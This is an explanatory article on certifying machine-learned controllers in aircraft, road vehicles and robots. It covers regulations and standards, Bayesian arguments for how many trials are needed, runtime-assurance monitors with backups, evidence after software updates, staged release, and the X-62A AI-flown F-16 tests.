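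The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined domain. It adds that designers can arrange the rest of the system to depend less on the model. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year government project, acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

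### Rules for automated driving

Road regulators have moved faster, mostly by requiring a safety case instead of a numerical target. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries with different systems, such as the United States, can write into their own law.

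The core requirement of the UN's draft global regulation is that an automated vehicle be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these measures than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs meeting report (2026).

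The performance requirements are qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No finite number of trials could establish this literally, so the manufacturer has to choose a measurable rate, argue that it leaves no unreasonable risk, and use simulation, track tests and road trials as evidence that the system meets it. A June amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulator.

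The drafters are still working out what a vehicle should be ready for. In May, an expert proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a vehicle may meet, so the dispute was about the definition of a road user, but a similar question arises for anything missing from the list. A guidance document meant to help authorities judge evidence consistently was also still in draft when the forum voted. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

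Reports differ on when the rules apply. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says they will apply in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says January 2027. Each date may refer to a different one of the two regulations.

A few rules for road vehicles contain numerical safety targets. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit. Demonstrating by driving that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, sets a target of one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions, but as in aviation, the target doesn't cover mistakes in software.

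Three voluntary standards deal with systems that do the wrong thing without any part breaking. ISO 21448 covers hazards from limited performance, such as a camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky, and from foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for manufacturers to reduce the unknown hazardous ones. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to learned components and, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety and artificial intelligence*, sets out safety-related properties that can support a convincing safety claim. BSI has also published a worked example for recognising traffic signs. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product and lists many hazards that a team might forget.

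| Framework | Failure rate it sets | Safety case | Operational domain and unforeseen conditions | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | One in a billion hours for catastrophic conditions, but none for software | Safety assessment and proof of compliance | Approved flight limits; backup systems | Separate security standards |
| EASA guidance on AI | None for the learned part | Evidence linked to the aircraft's safety assessment | Complete coverage of a declared domain; edge cases; monitoring in service | Cyber threats included |
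| UN driving rules | None | Required | Manufacturer describes the domain; reports from service reveal new hazards | Mostly separate UN cybersecurity rules |
| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer sets its own target | Argument for release | Search for unknown hazardous situations | Outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Safety assurance argument | Data and tests matched to the domain | Mostly a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 |
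| UL 4600 | None | Required | Domain plus a response to leaving it; lists of hazards; indicators that warn of false assumptions | Requires a security plan |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "careful and competent" human driver as its benchmark, which is nearly the same as the UN's. The government must issue a statement of safety principles explaining this standard. It has said it aims to apply the full Act in the second half of 2027.

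American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A safety case fits this system poorly, because two competent assessors can disagree about an argument. The United States has no federal standard for automated driving, and Sidley expected that the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into law. A country that decides it can't adopt such a regulation is expected to tell the UN forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes the agency's work checking how 81 existing standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs. For the driving itself, NHTSA still relies heavily on crash reports and recalls, so much of the evidence arrives after vehicles are released.

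### Combining design evidence with trials

When no rule sets the number of trials, developers often argue that good engineering should reduce how many are needed. Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood and others at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to make that argument precise. The method requires only a modest claim about the failure rate, rather than a complete prior distribution, and sets the rest of the prior to whatever is least favorable to the developer.

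Take the warehouse arm again, and suppose the buyer wants a failure rate below 1% of picks.

1. The reviewers state a prior claim. After studying the design, the simulations and the training data, they are 70% sure that the arm fails in at most 0.1% of picks.
2. The assessor assumes that if the reviewers are right, the failure rate is exactly 0.1%. This is the highest rate their claim allows, and so the one that makes a perfect record least likely.
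3. The assessor assumes that if they are wrong, the failure rate is just above 1%. Among unacceptable arms, this one has the best chance of passing the trials.
4. The arm makes n picks without a failure, and the assessor updates the two probabilities.

With θ for the reviewers' 70%, ε for the 0.1% and p for the 1%, the probability that the arm is acceptable is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

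An arm with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 79.3% chance of completing 232 picks without a failure, and an arm with a rate of 1% has a 9.7% chance. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.793 = 0.555 and 0.3 × 0.097 = 0.029. The probability that the arm is acceptable is therefore at least 0.555/(0.555 + 0.029), or 95%. No other prior that agrees with the reviewers' claim gives a lower probability. The zero-failure rule requires 299 picks, so the design evidence reduces the number needed by 67.

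### How much the prior claim matters

The obvious objection is that the reviewers' opinion produces the result and the trials are for show. Changing the opinion tests this:

| Prior probability that the arm fails in at most 0.1% of picks | Failure-free picks needed to be 95% sure it fails in fewer than 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The objection is fair for the last two rows. At 90%, the reviewers' confidence replaces more than two thirds of the trials, and at 95% it replaces all of them. But at 50% the method requires more picks than the zero-failure rule, so it doesn't automatically favour the seller. A reader who distrusts the reviewers can also use the row for a lower confidence and see how many more trials it requires.

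It is much harder to say why the reviewers should be 70% sure and not 50% or 90%. Their past judgements could help. If they had approved 20 earlier controllers and every one failed in at most 0.1% of picks, we could be 95% confident that their approvals are right at least 86% of the time. But confirming a failure rate that low for a single controller takes 2,995 picks without a failure, so few companies will have such a record. The reviewers must also form their opinion without the 232 picks, or the same trials will be counted twice.

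If one of the 232 picks fails, the probability that the arm is good drops to zero, because under the least favourable prior a good arm never fails. Assessors can avoid this by setting a floor on the failure rate, since no physical arm is perfect. With a floor of one failure in 100,000 picks, the probability is still only about 2%. That is too low to be a sensible estimate, but it shows that the 95% was not a general endorsement of the arm.

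The method also does not make it practical to test for aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even if reviewers were already 90% sure that a flight controller fails catastrophically no more than once in 10 billion hours, they would need about 830 million hours without a failure to be 95% sure that it meets the limit. For rates that low, almost all the confidence has to come from the design.

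### A simple program that can take over

Runtime assurance makes the problem easier by relying less on the learned controller. A monitor watches the system, and when danger is near, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup that engineers can verify by conventional means. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s, and ASTM International now publishes a standard practice for it in aircraft.

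The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose a campus robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It moves 0.4 metres before braking and another 1 metre before stopping. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds this takes. With 0.1 metres added for sensor error, the monitor must trigger when the pedestrian is 3.3 metres away. If a wet path halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 5.8 metres, and a monitor set for dry paths would act too late even though its code is correct.

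The gain in evidence can be large. If the learned controller creates a danger at rate d, and the monitor, switch or backup then fails with probability b, the accident rate is roughly

d × b + c

where c is the rate of accidents that the backup itself causes, for example by braking in front of a cyclist. About 300 hours without a dangerous approach support a d below one in 100 hours, and 2,995 staged approaches in which the robot always stops support a b below one in 1,000. If c is negligible, that gives less than one accident in 100,000 hours, at 90% confidence. Showing the same rate directly would take about 300,000 hours without an accident.

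The multiplication is valid only if the backup works equally well against the dangers that the learned controller actually creates. Suppose glare blinds a camera that the controller and the monitor share, and this causes 5% of the dangerous approaches. The backup fails in all of these, so the accident rate rises to about one in 2,000 hours, 50 times the calculated rate. A separate sensor of a different type would cost far less than the trials needed to rule this out.

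The monitor can also measure the wrong thing. A check on distance to obstacles wouldn't have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, because the lanes were empty. Torens and Gupta (2025) propose monitoring the operational domain during flight, including altitude, light and weather, to check whether conditions match the training data. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* examines this kind of monitoring for a camera system that detects other aircraft. Light and altitude are easy to measure, but a detector of unfamiliar images is usually another learned component, whose error rate has to be measured in separate trials.

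Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A footpath robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. The backup may also take over in a state it can't recover from, as may have happened in Tabbara and colleagues' overtaking task. A human backup needs time to understand what is happening, and EASA warns that putting a human in the loop isn't enough on its own.

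A cautious monitor also causes problems. On a crowded path, a robot that brakes for anyone within 5.8 metres will hardly move, and its owner will want to shorten the distance. Near the limit, control may switch rapidly between the two programs, which engineers can reduce by requiring a wider margin before the learned controller regains control. An attacker who knows the limit can also stop the robot by standing just inside it. If the policy is retrained with the monitor switched on, it may learn unsafe driving that relies on the monitor to intervene, which raises d.

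### What survives a software update

Much of the safety case still holds after retraining creates a new controller. Measurements of how often it rains or how fast pedestrians walk remain valid, as do tests of the brakes, because they don't depend on the controller. Evidence about the monitor is only partly valid, because the new policy may approach danger faster or from a different angle than the old one. A simulator that predicted the old controller's failures may not predict the new one's.

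One argument for carrying over the old record is that the new controller does nearly the same thing. Whatever the two controllers are like,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of runs in which they behave differently

The team can feed recorded sensor data to the new network and compare its commands with the old network's, which takes no physical trials. If the commands match throughout 10,000 recorded runs, the share of runs in which they differ is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. Adding this to the 1% bound from the old trials puts the new failure rate below 1.03%, with 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

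A retrained network's commands almost never match the old ones exactly, and even a small difference would have changed what the sensors picked up next, which a recording can't show. The team therefore needs to set a tolerance and argue that differences within it don't build up over a run. That argument is plausible for a slow robot that constantly corrects its path, but much less so for a racing drone. The method is also useless for the updates a team most wants to make, those meant to fix failures, because the new controller has to behave differently in those cases.

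Another argument is based on the training process. If the same process has produced 20 updates in a row and none was worse than the version before, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of such updates are no worse. This assumes that the updates are alike, and a new type of network or a new source of data would undermine that assumption. Showing that each update was no worse also took many trials.

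Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use the old arm's record as partial evidence about an updated one. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old arm fails in at most 0.1% of picks, and 80% sure that the updated arm is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 75% sure that the updated arm also fails in at most 0.1% of picks, however the two claims are related. With that as the prior, 204 new picks without a failure are enough to make the assessor 95% sure that the updated arm fails in fewer than 1%. Without the old record, the zero-failure rule would require 299.

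I would be wrong to treat all this as optional paperwork.

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to check whether each software update affects an existing approval and to record which version each vehicle runs.

### Releasing in stages

Once a controller or an update has passed its trials, the operator can release it gradually, so that an undiscovered fault harms few people. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes continuous safety assurance across a system's whole life, and the UN driving rules make monitoring in service compulsory. For the campus robots, the stages might be:

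| Stage | Robots | Safeguard | Hours without a dangerous approach before the next stage | Rate supported | Working days at 8 hours per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | An attendant walks beside each robot | 300 | below 1 in 100 hours | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | Remote operators can stop any robot | 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 hours | 19 |
| 3 | 100 | Monitor and backup, with spot checks | 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 hours | 38 |

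The periods in the last column are dangerously short. All 100 robots run the same software and share the same weather, so 38 days around June are weak evidence of how they will perform in November. The operator should set a minimum number of days as well as hours, and treat night work or a new campus as a separate stage. Removing the attendant also changes the test, because pedestrians may keep clear of a robot with a person beside it.

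The operator needs a stopping rule too, and it has to allow for constant checking. Suppose the operator will tolerate one dangerous approach per 1,000 hours. A betting test, like the one for comparing controllers, can raise the alarm when the rate is higher. The gambler starts with $1, and after k dangerous approaches in t hours has

4ᵏ × e^(−0.003t)

These stakes work best if the true rate is four per 1,000 hours. If the true rate is one per 1,000 or less, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The operator therefore stops the release at $20, which is reached if a third event occurs within about 388 hours, a fourth within 850 or a fifth within 1,312.

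This test reacts slowly after a long period without events. After 5,000 hours without one, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need 13 events in quick succession to reach $20. The operator should therefore restart the bet with each new stage and software version. Frequent restarts create more chances for a false alarm, but an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a missed fault.

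Any injury, or any event that the safety case called impossible, should stop the release at once, regardless of the statistics. The rule should also specify who can restart the release and what evidence they need, because a company with 100 idle robots will be under pressure to find an innocent explanation.

### The X-62A test flights

The best-known learned controllers to fly a full-size fighter did so under most of these safeguards. They flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022 AI agents flew it for more than 17 hours over Edwards Air Force Base in California, manoeuvring against simulated opponents. In September 2023 it flew close-range dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials, announced the dogfights in April 2024.

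The agents flew in controlled test airspace, and nobody fired live weapons. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and only then allowed nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The AI's commands went through the X-62A's simulation system. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, that system disconnects automatically and returns control to the ordinary F-16 flight controls. Safety pilots aboard could also disconnect it, but DARPA said the pilots never needed to during the dogfights.

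This is runtime assurance with a highly trained pilot as part of the backup. It works because the pilot has followed the manoeuvre from the start and can take over from the AI, flying the X-62A as a normal F-16.

DARPA and the Air Force presented the flights as proof that a learned controller could fly dynamic combat manoeuvres safely and within the norms that human pilots follow. In AlphaDogfight, by contrast, the agents routinely broke training rules. DARPA and the Air Force did not claim that the AI was the better fighter, and DARPA has not said who won. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that the team could start testing AI in the air.

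The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. The flights are evidence that this team could test learned controllers without an accident, but they are much weaker evidence about any one controller. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had needed the safety pilot, the chance of needing the safety pilot could still be as high as 13% per flight.

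An assessor would also want to know how often the automatic limits disconnected the AI, because each time the backup may have prevented something worse. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft for about an hour while the AI flew, with a safety pilot in the other seat. His flight showed considerable confidence in the complete system, including the safety pilot. An uncrewed fighter with the same AI would lack that pilot, the most capable part of the system, so its designers would need separate evidence for whatever replaced the pilot.
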